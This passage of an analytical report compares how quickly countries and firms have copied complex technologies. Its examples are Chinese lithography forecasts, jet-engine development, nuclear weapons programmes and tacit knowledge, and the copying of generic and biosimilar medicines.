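They estimated the date of each milestone in two ways. First, they took how long the world's industry, or ASML, needed to go from early development to commercial production, and added it to a date when China started. Second, they matched China's best machine in 2025 to an old ASML machine and assumed that China would take as long as ASML had from there. For DUV, for example, they judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a machine capable of 7-nanometre production 8 years later, in 2015, and TSMC began commercial production at that generation 11 years later, in 2018. Adding those gaps to 2025 gives 2033 for a Chinese machine capable of 7-nanometre production and 2036 for commercial production.

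| Milestone | Method | Years needed | Counted from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV for 7-nanometre chips | Industry history | 30 or 27 | 2002 or 2011 | 2032 to 2038 |
| DUV for 7-nanometre chips | Matching machines | 8 or 11 | 2025 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV for 5-nanometre chips | Industry history | 23 | 2015 or 2021 | 2038 to 2044 |
| EUV for 5-nanometre chips | Matching machines | 12 or 14 | 2025 | 2037 to 2039 |

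These estimates are base rates, to be adjusted in light of other evidence. They rest almost entirely on one company's history and assume that a follower needs as long as the leader did. Mansfield's imitators took about 70% as long on average. If that ratio held here, the machine-matching method would give 2031 to 2033 for DUV and 2033 to 2035 for EUV. These dates are only illustrative, because Mansfield's products varied enormously and few were nearly as complicated as an EUV machine.

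There are good reasons to expect China to develop EUV machines faster than ASML did. Its engineers know that EUV works, and that they can skip the liquid xenon that ASML tried before settling on tin. They have also learned from former ASML staff, and the state is willing to pay for work that private investors might abandon. But ASML started with world-leading suppliers such as Zeiss and developed its machines alongside the best chipmakers, while China's suppliers and chipmakers are less experienced. Chinese firms also have less than 1% of the market for some of the light-sensitive coatings that even DUV machines need. Low and colleagues did not quantify the overall effect of these factors.

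The July news is consistent with the forecast, although some journalists thought otherwise. ChinaTechNews, for example, ran it under the headline *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Starting production is an earlier milestone than large-scale commercial use, and the forecast already reflected Yuliangsheng's prototype and its plan for mass production from 2027. Under the forecast, the 2027 machine would still need work before it could make 7-nanometre chips in volume. The five machines undergoing validation do show a Chinese firm starting production somewhat ahead of the plan, which is a modest reason to favour the early end of the range.

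A prediction from the bank UBS is harder to reconcile with the forecast. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS expected China to produce immersion machines in high volume between about 2028 and 2031, but thought EUV machines unlikely within a decade. UBS put China's technology level with ASML's in about 2004, three years behind the level that Low and colleagues assumed for DUV, so it must expect China to move much faster than ASML did. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because high-volume production of machines good enough for 28-nanometre chips would fulfil UBS's prediction without meeting the AI Futures milestone. Low and colleagues said that the best sign of faster progress would be SMIC installing many domestic machines on its production lines. The 20 machines planned for 2027 will be the first real chance to see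 whether it does.

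## Why have jet engines been so hard to copy?

Jet engines were easy to copy at first. A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas backwards, which pushes the aircraft forwards. The escaping gas also spins a turbine, a wheel of blades that drives the compressor. In October 1941 Britain sent the American company General Electric (GE) an engine designed by Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, along with drawings of a newer version. GE had its own version running within about six months, and an American jet flew in October 1942. GE had the absorptive capacity to do this because it already made aircraft turbochargers, which also use a turbine in hot exhaust gas.

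The Soviet Union had less help. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell it some Nene engines, then among the most powerful in the world, but without a licence to make them. Soviet engineers took them apart and had a copy in production by 1948. China then copied an improved Soviet version as its WP-5, according to Alpha Defense's *The Dragon's Combustion Chamber* (2026). Both countries had built engines from one British design in little more than a decade, but China's next attempt to make a British engine took about thirty years.

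### What changed inside the engine

A jet engine gets more work out of each kilogram of air if the gas enters the turbine hotter. Early designers had to keep the gas cool enough for solid metal blades to survive. In *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* (Kok, 2026), the aviation analyst Mayur Patel says modern turbine blades have to withstand 1,600°C and forces of 10 to 30 tonnes for thousands of hours. That temperature is above the melting point of the nickel alloys in these blades, which is roughly 1,300 to 1,400°C.

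The blades survive because air from the compressor cools them. The air flows through narrow passages inside each blade and leaves through tiny holes, forming a cooler film over the surface. But the metal is still hot enough to creep, or slowly stretch under load. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and creep damage tends to start at the boundaries between them, so engine makers cast each blade as a single crystal.

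To do this, a foundry makes a wax blade around a ceramic core shaped like the cooling passages, coats the wax in more ceramic, and melts it out to leave a mould. Workers pour in molten alloy and lower the mould very slowly out of the furnace, so the metal solidifies from the bottom up. A narrow spiral channel at the base lets only one crystal through to fill the mould. A chemical bath then dissolves the core. If the temperature is slightly wrong, a second crystal can start growing, and if the core shifts, one wall of the blade comes out too thin. A rival who cuts up a finished blade can measure its shape and analyse its alloy, but will not learn how fast the mould moved or how many blades the foundry threw away.

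A low yield is expensive, but a flawed blade that passes inspection is worse. Suppose one blade in a hundred has a hidden flaw that will shorten its life, and the hottest part of the turbine has 60 blades. The chance that an engine has no flawed blades is 0.99^60, or about 55%, so about 45% of engines will wear out early. If only one blade in a thousand is flawed, about 6% will.

This is why a country can make excellent blades and still lack a reliable engine. Patel thought China's trouble was producing single-crystal parts consistently and at scale. In *China pushes superalloy R&D for aircraft engines* (Zhao 2026), a researcher at China's state engine maker, the Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC), said the country already used single-crystal alloys widely in new engines and had come close to the world's best in some areas. Patel and the researcher could both be right, although the researcher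 was describing his own employer's work.

Learning by doing is also slow, because creep and cracking take a long time to appear. A fighter that flies 200 hours a year takes five years to put 1,000 hours on an engine. Engineers can run an engine on a test stand for 1,000 hours in six weeks, but steady running does not strain the metal the way repeated heating and cooling do. If a blade cracks after 600 hours, they have to work out whether the alloy, the casting or the cooling was at fault, change something, and wait again.

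### The Spey licence

In the 1960s, Rolls-Royce developed the Spey Mk 202 engine, which powered the British version of the Phantom fighter. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) describes how an engine factory in the Chinese city of Xi'an asked to buy it in the early 1970s. The engine was nearing the end of its service life, but it was a generation ahead of anything Chinese industry could make.

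The 1975 agreement licensed the factory to produce the Spey. The factory also acquired advanced machine tools and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short training courses. The physicists Collins studied had copied a laser with much less help.

But the factory agreed to assemble only ten engines, six from British kits and four from parts it made itself. The plan was to take some samples apart, study them, and then make the engine independently. Rolls-Royce sent advisers to Xi'an, but their hosts kept them out of the production areas. Instead, Chinese engineers went to the advisers' hotels to ask them questions.

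This arrangement kept out much of the tacit knowledge the factory needed. Advisers on the factory floor might have noticed a worker setting up a machine badly, but from a hotel they could only answer questions, and the engineers, like the visitors to the laser laboratories Collins studied, may not have known what to ask. The advisers were baffled, and said that the factory would master the process only by producing engines in series. Rolls-Royce would presumably have earned more from a longer production run, but the advice was sound. Making four engines allows two doublings of cumulative output, while a thousand allows about ten.

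In 1980 China proposed developing a new version of the Spey with Rolls-Royce. Rolls-Royce refused because it saw no market for an improved version of an obsolete engine. Progress remained slow until the second half of the 1990s, when the Chinese authorities accepted closer co-operation. In 1996 the factory and Rolls-Royce set up a joint venture to make turbine parts for civilian aircraft. In 2001 Rolls-Royce sold China another 90 reconditioned Speys and reportedly agreed to a new production licence. China certified its own version, the WS-9, in 2003, and series production began in the late 2000s.

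In *Powering Proliferation*, Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues date the original sale to 1976 and the first home-grown engines to 2013. On either account, series production began more than 30 years after the sale, although people had expected it to take about ten.

Missing know-how was only part of the problem. Cheung and colleagues think the industry may have failed to catch up mainly because China's leaders gave it too little support, putting nuclear weapons and missiles first. The Cultural Revolution disrupted the industry, and military budgets fell sharply in the 1980s. Over 20 years China invested 150 million yuan in one of its main jet engines, the WP-6, about 5% of what a comparable Western programme would have cost. The industry also lacked experienced people, partly because China's break with the Soviet Union in 1960 had cut short the training of its engineers. A richer follower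 with more experienced engineers would probably have needed much less than 30 years. The programme did better once the factory worked more closely with Rolls-Royce, but Chinese spending on absorbing foreign technology was also rising by then, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### From first flight to reliable service

For its next generation of fighter engines, China instead bought finished engines from Russia to use while it developed its own. Holderness and colleagues say the first of the Chinese engines, the WS-10, grew out of reverse engineering the Su-27, a Russian fighter that China had a licence to build. Early versions wore out very quickly. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) cites a report that Chinese engines at one point needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 for the Su-27's. The WS-10 has since improved greatly. By 2025 it was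 in widespread front-line service, and a later version became the main engine for production models of the J-20, China's stealth fighter (Newdick, 2026, *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*).

The J-20 was meant to have a more powerful engine, the WS-15, which would let it cruise faster than sound without burning extra fuel in the exhaust. China began work on the engine in the late 1990s. A WS-15 exploded during a ground test in 2015, and three years later an anonymous source said that engineers still hadn't found the main cause. The engine first flew on a J-20 in 2022, according to a Chinese expert cited by Holderness and colleagues, and a J-20 prototype reportedly flew with two in 2023.

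It is unclear how widely the WS-15 has entered service. In early December 2026, two upgraded J-20s rehearsing for the Zhuhai airshow still had WS-10 engines. Newdick thought this could mean that the WS-15 was still having trouble, or that the latest WS-10s were good enough.

A few days later AECC displayed a high-thrust fighter engine called the Tianshan at the same show. AECC said it performed comparably to leading foreign engines, and Xinhua's *China's flagship airshow opens with advanced military equipment making public debuts* (2026) stated that advanced fighters were already using it. But Liang (2026), in *China's new-generation high-thrust Tianshan turbofan engine reaches internationally advanced standards*, noted that official sources had not confirmed which fighters. The Tianshan may or may not be the WS-15, though Narayanan (2024), in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine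 development*, lists the WS-15 under a different name, Emei. If China now has such an engine in regular service, it is about 20 years behind the United States, whose F-22 entered service in 2005 with engines that let it cruise faster than sound.

Thrust is also easier to demonstrate than reliability. In September 2025 Steve Russell, who runs the GE unit that develops new engines, told an audience in Washington that American reliability was "still an order of magnitude better than theirs". According to FlightGlobal, he explained that Chinese engines run for hundreds of hours before an overhaul and American ones for thousands. Russell also said that the Chinese were catching up. Both claims served his interests, because his unit wanted government money for new engines and a shrinking lead is a good argument for spending more. Holderness and colleagues estimate a smaller gap, with Chinese engines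 lasting at best a quarter as long as Western ones. A fighter that flies 200 hours a year would need an engine overhaul every two and a half years if its engine lasted 500 hours, but only every ten years if it lasted 2,000.

An air force can tolerate this by keeping spare engines and more mechanics. Airlines need engines that run for long periods with little maintenance, so passenger jets are a harder test. China's C919 airliner uses the LEAP-1C, which GE makes with the French firm Safran. The United States suspended sales of the engine to China for about two months in 2025, which gave China another reason to want its own.

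AECC has been developing a replacement, the CJ-1000A, since 2016, and has flown it on a military transport aircraft. By late November 2026 it had completed most of the tests for certification, the regulator's approval for passenger flights. Yu (于, 2026) reported in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* that an industry source hoped for approval in 2027 or 2028. Test flights on the C919 would follow, and the regulator would have to recheck the aircraft because a new engine changes the loads on the wing and the control system. Analysts who spoke to Kok expected mass production around 2030 and international certification some years after Chinese certification. The LEAP family entered airline service in 2016, so the competitive-production lag would be at least 14 years, and longer if the first Chinese engines prove less reliable.

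### What spies can bring home

China has also tried to steal engine technology. An American court convicted Xiaoqing Zheng, a US citizen, in 2022 of conspiring to steal GE's turbine secrets, which Holderness and colleagues say concerned turbine seals, and sentenced him to two years in prison. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, was sentenced to 20 years for plotting to steal GE's technology. Xu had approached experts at Western aerospace firms for manufacturing data. He also wanted them to talk to Chinese engineers, which suggests that his employers knew documents would not be enough.

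Such cases include only people who got caught, so they are weak evidence of how much theft succeeds. Holderness and colleagues found that China had not turned stolen information into engines as good as Western ones. The information may still have saved China time, as the CIA believed stolen documents had done for Soviet weapons designers. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post), Gilli and Gilli argued that stolen data helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only a few problems left to solve. If so, stolen data should help China more now than it did in the 1990s.

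### Has complexity ended the follower's advantage?

Gilli and Gilli argue that, in advanced weapons, followers have largely lost their advantage over leaders. That advantage comes from skipping the research and avoiding the leader's mistakes. It requires that the follower can acquire the necessary skills and factories fairly easily, and that the leader's know-how spreads quickly. In their view, rising complexity has undermined both conditions.

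In the 1930s a combat aircraft had hundreds of components. By the 2010s it had about 300,000, many with very fine tolerances. In a jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can matter. Components can also interfere with one another, and the number of possible pairs rises from about 45,000 with 300 components to about 45 billion with 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers learn which ones do largely through testing. This knowledge is spread across thousands of people, so one defector or stolen file can carry only a small part of it.

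Gilli and Gilli compare two countries that tried to match a rival's weapon. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, even though its navy had earlier ignored intelligence about the design. China began work on a rival to the F-22 in the late 1990s. It had far more help than Germany, including some 50 terabytes of stolen data, and spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Its fighter, the J-20, still took about 20 years to enter service, as long as the F-22 had, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22. In contrast, the imitators Mansfield studied were on average faster than the innovators.

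Their argument from aircraft prices is weaker. They say that a J-20 costs only 14 to 20% less than an F-22, but the prices they quote ($100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22) imply a saving of 16 to 30%. Unit prices are also a poor measure of how much copying saved on research.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz had earlier written that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy, a view that Gilli and Gilli criticised. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article, and the Gillis replied, in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues' *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019). Robert Farley objected to the choice of cases. He thought *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies, while stealth required new research, according to the Gillis' answer in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). The difference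 in how fast the two were copied might then reflect the kind of innovation rather than the century. The original article partly answers this objection, since Germany also had to catch up in turbines and in the equipment for aiming guns at long range.

Jet engines allow a better comparison, because the technology is the same in both periods. The Soviet Union copied the Nene in about two years without a licence, while China needed more than 30 years to produce the Spey with one. This supports Gilli and Gilli, but not decisively, because the Soviet Union already had a large aircraft-engine industry in 1946, while China in 1975 was poor and short of engineers. Japan in the 1980s and 1990s was neither poor nor short of engineers, and it had decades of experience building weapons with the United States. Yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice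 as much.

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (2019) argues that export controls and intellectual property law also slow the spread of technology. These restrictions cannot explain most of the delay with the Spey, because Britain had agreed to the transfer. They matter more for recent engines, since Chinese firms still depend on imported machine tools to make the most complex parts. The article also says that Gilli and Gilli neglect the arms trade, which is a fair criticism because Russian engines kept Chinese fighters flying while China's own engines improved.

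China's progress since 2019 has weakened the more pessimistic parts of the argument. Gilli and Gilli doubted that China's interim engines for the J-20 were reliable, but a later version of the WS-10 powered the production aircraft. The difficulty of copying an engine also seems to depend less on the number of components than on the materials and the years it takes to discover faults in them. A whole fighter has far more parts than its engine, yet Holderness and colleagues judged that China could build advanced airframes before it could build a fully indigenous engine.

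But Gilli and Gilli claimed that China could not catch up cheaply and quickly, not that it would fail, and the WS-15 and CJ-1000A support that claim. Meanwhile, GE and its rival Pratt & Whitney are sharing up to $3.5 billion in American research funding to develop engines that can switch between high thrust and low fuel consumption in flight. If those engines enter service before China's are reliable, the gap could widen again even as Chinese engines improve.

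## What do nuclear weapons show about know-how that states try to contain?

Governments have tried harder to contain nuclear weapons than almost any other technology, but nine countries have built them since the United States first did in 1945. All nine took longer than the Americans, even though the Americans started without knowing that such a weapon would work.

The dates below are approximate. Most come from MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on the sociology of technology.

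| Country | Programme began | First successful test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| Israel | about 1957 | None acknowledged; weapon by about 1968 | 11 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| South Africa | 1971 | None; weapon by 1979 | 8 |
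| Pakistan | 1972 | 1998; weapon some years earlier | up to 26 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 2009 | 29 |

For nuclear weapons, the length of a programme is a better guide than the first-copy lag, because the lag includes the years before a state started its programme. North Korea's first successful test came 64 years after the American one, but North Korea started 38 years after the United States did.

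### Why did later programmes take longer?

*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a 2012 study by the political scientist Hymans, counted 17 countries that had made a definite decision to build a nuclear weapon. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average, even though later programmes could draw on decades of published physics and most of the countries had already run a research reactor.

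Hymans admitted that the data are poor because governments hide these programmes, but other researchers' lists show the same trend. The average for the later successes also depends heavily on North Korea. The other two took about 11 years on average, still longer than seven.

Hymans attributed the slowdown to management. A nuclear programme needs large numbers of scientists and engineers to do meticulous work for years, and he argued that they do it best when political leaders respect their professionalism. In countries with weak institutions, leaders can easily interfere and wreck their own projects. According to a review from the Carnegie Endowment (2013), his example of good management is China, where Mao Zedong gave the programme high priority and its organiser, Nie Rongzhen, had the freedom to run it well. In Yugoslavia, Tito ordered his generals to build a weapon after India's 1974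 test, but they never did.

Treaties and export controls could also explain the slowdown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members promise not to spread nuclear weapons and, in most cases, not to build them, took effect in 1970, the year Hymans uses to divide his cases. Hymans acknowledged the "battery of export controls, safeguards and inspections" that countries had developed since the 1940s in an interview for The Diplomat (Keck 2012, *Jacques E. C. Hymans*). *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen* (Foreign Policy in Focus) also points to sabotaged imports, sanctions and the killing of scientists in Iran's case.

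Treaty membership matches the outcomes rather well. Six of the seven later programmes that had not succeeded were in countries that belonged to the treaty for at least part of the time (Brazil was the exception). South Africa and Pakistan built their weapons outside it, and North Korea withdrew six years before its successful test. This doesn't prove the treaty stopped the others, because less determined governments may have been more willing to join. But a member with a secret programme has to hide it from inspectors, which makes it harder to hire people and buy equipment.

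Another possibility is that later governments felt less urgency. Stalin gave the Soviet programme top priority because he faced a rival that already had the weapon. Hymans replied that his list includes only dedicated programmes and that France succeeded in just over five years even though several prime ministers tried to bury the decision.

The countries trying to build the weapon also changed. By 1970, most of those with the strongest science and industry had either built it or decided against it, so many of the later attempts came from countries with less absorptive capacity. Weak institutions, outside controls and a shortage of engineers often occur together, and 17 cases are too few to separate their effects. South Africa was an exception that started late and still finished quickly, and Hymans called its programme the only truly efficient one launched after 1970.

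### What spies gave the Soviet Union

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the weapon the United States was about to test. Fuchs belonged to a British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first nuclear weapons. A young American physicist there, Ted Hall, was also spying for the Soviet Union. Having two sources reassured Soviet officials that the information wasn't a trap. Altogether, spies supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material. The American government published a general history of the project in August 1945, and Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems to solve.

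Soviet scientists had begun a design of their own but decided it was safer to copy the American one. The copy still took them four years. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, later said that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people to staff the new design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

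The stolen information did save effort, because Soviet managers knew which American approaches had succeeded and could pursue fewer. The Americans had pursued several at once because they didn't know which would work.

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a nuclear weapon by 1951 or 1952 without spying. If he is right, espionage saved two or three years, since the first Soviet test was in 1949. Soviet scientists did test their own design in 1951, but by then they had learned a great deal from building a copy of the American bomb. Even two years may have mattered, because the Korean War began ten months after the first Soviet test.

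Britain had much better access than the Soviet Union to the people involved. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, points out that both countries learned from Fuchs, but Britain had Fuchs in person while the Soviet Union had only his documents. More than 20 members of the British team had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, and the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, so they wrote a manual from memory, hoping it would spare them from repeating most of the Americans' work.

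British scientists could describe the finished American weapon very clearly, but they had not worked on every part of it and often did not know how to make what they were describing. In 1944 British planners expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all their atomic research, but by the start of 1952 they had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Britain's weapon took five years and differed from the American original.

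Britain spent less than the Soviet Union, and other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff, so the comparison does not show that documents are worth more than people. But twenty experienced people were clearly not enough to carry the know-how of an organisation that had employed thousands.

### When help does and doesn't speed a programme

Political scientists disagree about how much a foreign government can help another country build nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if another country had given them sensitive assistance, such as weapon designs or help making nuclear material. Alexander Montgomery's *Stop Helping Me* (2013) argued that such assistance often fails to speed up a programme and can even slow it down. A government that imports equipment its own people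 do not understand may spend years trying to make it work instead of training them.

Both patterns are hard to interpret. Suppliers may prefer to help countries that were likely to succeed anyway, which would make assistance look more useful than it is. The weakest programmes may also seek the most help, which would make assistance look less useful than it is.

The cases suggest that the kind of help matters. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers in the 1950s, then broke its promise to supply a prototype weapon and withdrew its advisers in 1960. China tested a weapon four years later. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, proven design from China, yet according to American officials it needed several years to master it. One official said that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis concluded that the design had little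 effect on how quickly Pakistan built a weapon. Libya tried to buy almost everything it needed from a Pakistani smuggling network and gave up in 2003 without a weapon.

Training increases a follower's ability to absorb know-how, while a design is useful mainly to people who already have some of that ability. China's Soviet-trained engineers could keep working after their teachers left, but even with this training, China took nine years.

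### Judgement by apprenticeship

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, asked what a competent physicist would still lack after reading all the documents. They interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly from Los Alamos and its Californian rival, Livermore. The sociologists, who had no security clearance, asked how designers worked and how they knew whether to trust a result, but did not ask about particular weapons.

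The designers had enormous computer programs that predicted how a weapon would perform, but did not fully trust them. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured power of the explosion came within 25% of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Experienced designers therefore had to judge which parts of a calculation to believe, and whether a small change in manufacture mattered. In the late 1980s, factories sent Livermore 150 to 200 questions a month for each type of weapon about parts that were slightly scratched or nicked.

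New designers learned this judgement by working alongside senior ones, who reviewed their calculations and their interpretations of test results. Interviewees said a recruit took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer tried to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer needed to know, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". The United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s by one estimate, and about 70 by another.

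The weapons designers had an interest in sounding irreplaceable. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and one of their main arguments was that judgement depends on testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority of designers who favoured a ban also thought judgement was important, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had more reason to say that computer programs were enough without it.

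### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Judgement that passes only from person to person can die out. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could, in a limited sense, uninvent nuclear weapons if all design and testing stopped for about two generations. By then, the last experienced designers would have died without successors. Their documents would survive, but a later generation could not simply follow them and would have to reinvent much of the work.

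Mackenzie and Spinardi conceded several objections to their argument. A later generation would know that nuclear weapons are possible, which the first designers did not. It could also learn some of the relevant skills in the civilian nuclear industry. Most of the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, in which small changes can have large effects, and a government content with a crude weapon might need much less judgement. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they accepted that somebody willing to take short cuts might succeed reasonably quickly, and said that South Africa had done this to some extent.

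The history of first tests supports the last objection. Every foreign programme that had tested a weapon by 1995 seems to have succeeded the first time, whereas newcomers should often have failed if local know-how were indispensable. The one exception came later, when North Korea's first test failed in 2006.

Later steps weren't always harder, though. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, while France took eight. By then each country had trained its own designers, so it already had much of the tacit knowledge it needed.

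In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) takes a broader view of uninvention. Ritchie argues that lasting disarmament requires dismantling the whole system of materials, skills and institutions that supports the weapons, and changing what the weapons mean to people. Letting tacit knowledge fade is only one part of that.

The United States has tested part of the argument since 1992, when it stopped nuclear explosions but kept its laboratories. By 2005 the designers still working there who had taken a weapon from first concept into service would have fitted into one bus, according to the official in charge of the stockpile, quoted in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. But the laboratories have trained a new generation with supercomputers and smaller experiments, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. Los Alamos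 National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to preserving and teaching what its staff know.

The new designers cannot check their judgement against a full test, so it is hard to tell how good it is. During an earlier pause in testing that began in 1958, designers grew more confident in their computer programs, especially as some senior colleagues left. When testing resumed three years later, they found that they had badly underestimated how some weapons would change with age.

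### How a leader forgot

The United States has also forgotten how to make a material it once made routinely. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. American factories made it in the 1980s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the warheads, needed more about twenty years later, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes government auditors for this account. The auditors' own report, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), put the resulting cost at $69 million and the delay at a year or more.

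The agency anticipated the problem and planned to build a new factory early, practise in an existing pilot plant and look for a substitute material. But it opened the factory about a year late, didn't use the pilot plant as planned and put off work on the substitute. GAO thought that the agency might have avoided the delay by following its plan. GAO also found that the agency no longer had the knowledge, expertise or facilities to make Fogbank. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation took the report as evidence of bad management rather than a lack of expertise, but the report describes both.

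Better records might not have been enough. Los Alamos's *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009) explained that the original makers had not known that one feature of their process was essential, so they could not have recorded that it was. This is a clear case of what Collins called unrecognised knowledge. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* drew the more relaxed lesson from the article that the laboratory only had to give the task some emphasis. The agency did recover the process within a few years, but it had plenty of money and had to relearn how to make only one material.

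### Scarce know-how or scarce material?

Every foreign programme had to obtain nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and nearly all had to make the material themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted that the length of a programme therefore cannot show how long the design alone would have taken. Making the material was usually by far the larger job. At just one of the American production sites, the construction workforce reached 45,000.

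The Livermore laboratory is the closest thing to a clean test of whether nuclear material and records are enough without experienced designers. When it opened in September 1952, it could use American nuclear material and read Los Alamos's records, but few of its staff had designed a nuclear weapon. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the tower that held the weapon standing. Its first successful test came in March 1955, two and a half years after the laboratory opened.

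Lack of know-how can therefore delay a rich and well-informed team even when it has all the material it needs. Two and a half years probably overstates the delay for a team willing to copy existing designs, because Livermore deliberately tried new ones. But a poorer country without access to the records might well take longer.

In most countries the two obstacles are harder to separate, because making the material also takes skill. Iraq began its programme in the mid-1970s, spent heavily, collected the published science and bought advanced equipment from Western companies. By the Gulf War of 1991 it had neither enough material nor a finished design. An Israeli air raid had destroyed its reactor in 1981, but a shortage of skilled people had also held back both the production of material and the design.

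Controls on nuclear material, like controls on advanced AI chips, work in large part because the controlled item is hard to make, but they can fail when information leaks. In the 1940s the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, but stolen information helped the Soviet Union manage with the poorer ore it had.

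## Why can some medicines be copied at once and others hardly at all?

Some medicines face several competing copies as soon as the law allows, while others have none for decades. Much of the difference depends on whether a rival can show that its copy matches the original.

Most tablets contain a small-molecule drug, which chemists make through a series of reactions. Its molecules are identical and often have only a few dozen atoms each (aspirin has 21). Ordinary laboratory instruments can confirm the drug's structure and measure any impurities, so a rival doesn't need the original maker's process. It can develop its own, test the result, and adjust the process until its drug matches the original.

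Under American law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a copy of a drug, called a generic, if it has the same active ingredient as the original and the body absorbs it in the same way. The generic's maker does not have to repeat the original clinical trials. FDA's *2025 First Generic Drug Approvals* lists nine firms whose tablets of rivaroxaban, a blood thinner sold as Xarelto, were approved on the same day in May 2025. Approved drugs do not always go on sale immediately, but all nine firms had convinced the FDA that they could make rivaroxaban tablets.

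Biologics, such as antibodies, are medicines made in living cells. An antibody has more than 20,000 atoms, and the cells attach chains of sugars that vary from one molecule to the next, so each batch is a mixture of slightly different molecules. Small changes in how the manufacturer feeds the cells, or how warm it keeps them, can alter these sugars and sometimes the way the drug works. No test can prove that two batches are identical in every respect, so a rival using its own cells and process can only show that its product is highly similar. Regulators therefore call the copy a biosimilar.

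### The cost of copying

The US Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2009 that a generic took three to five years to develop and cost $1–5 million. A biosimilar typically takes six to nine years and costs $100–300 million, according to AJMC (2025). On these figures, a biosimilar takes about twice as long as a generic and costs at least 20 times as much.

The Commission also expected only two or three biosimilars to compete with each biologic, compared with ten or more generics for a popular small-molecule drug. That estimate was too low for the biggest sellers. By 2024 the FDA had approved ten biosimilars of Humira, an arthritis drug that was once the world's best-selling medicine. But in 2025 the data company IQVIA found biosimilars in development for only about a tenth of the 118 biologics that would lose protection in the United States over the next decade. Many of the rest probably sell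 too little to repay an investment of $100 million, so the lack of a copy doesn't show that nobody could make one.

Part of the cost has been a clinical trial comparing the biosimilar's effectiveness with the original's. The trial usually needs 400 to 600 patients, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), and the FDA says it takes one to three years and costs $24 million on average. In October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping this requirement for many biosimilars, because laboratory tests are generally better at detecting differences between two products. To qualify, both products must be highly purified and each be made from cells descended from a single ancestor, and scientists must understand how the measured features affect the drug's performance, according to Goodwin's *New FDA Guidance Aims to Simplify the Biosimilar Approval Process* (2025). The biosimilar's maker would still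 have to test how the body absorbs and clears the drug. A further proposal could save about $20 million per product on those tests, according to Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026).

Biologics are thus becoming more like small molecules, in that better analysis can replace some of the evidence from patients. *Streamlining the Development of Biosimilar Medicines* (2024), by the Biosimilars Council, an industry body, says that dropping the trials could cut development costs by up to 40%. That probably overstates the typical saving, since a $24 million trial is only 8 to 24% of a $100–300 million budget. The Council also expects the change to save 12 to 18 months, but that would still leave at least four and a half years of work, much of it spent developing cells and a process whose product matches the original closely enough.

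### Premarin and the problem of knowing what to copy

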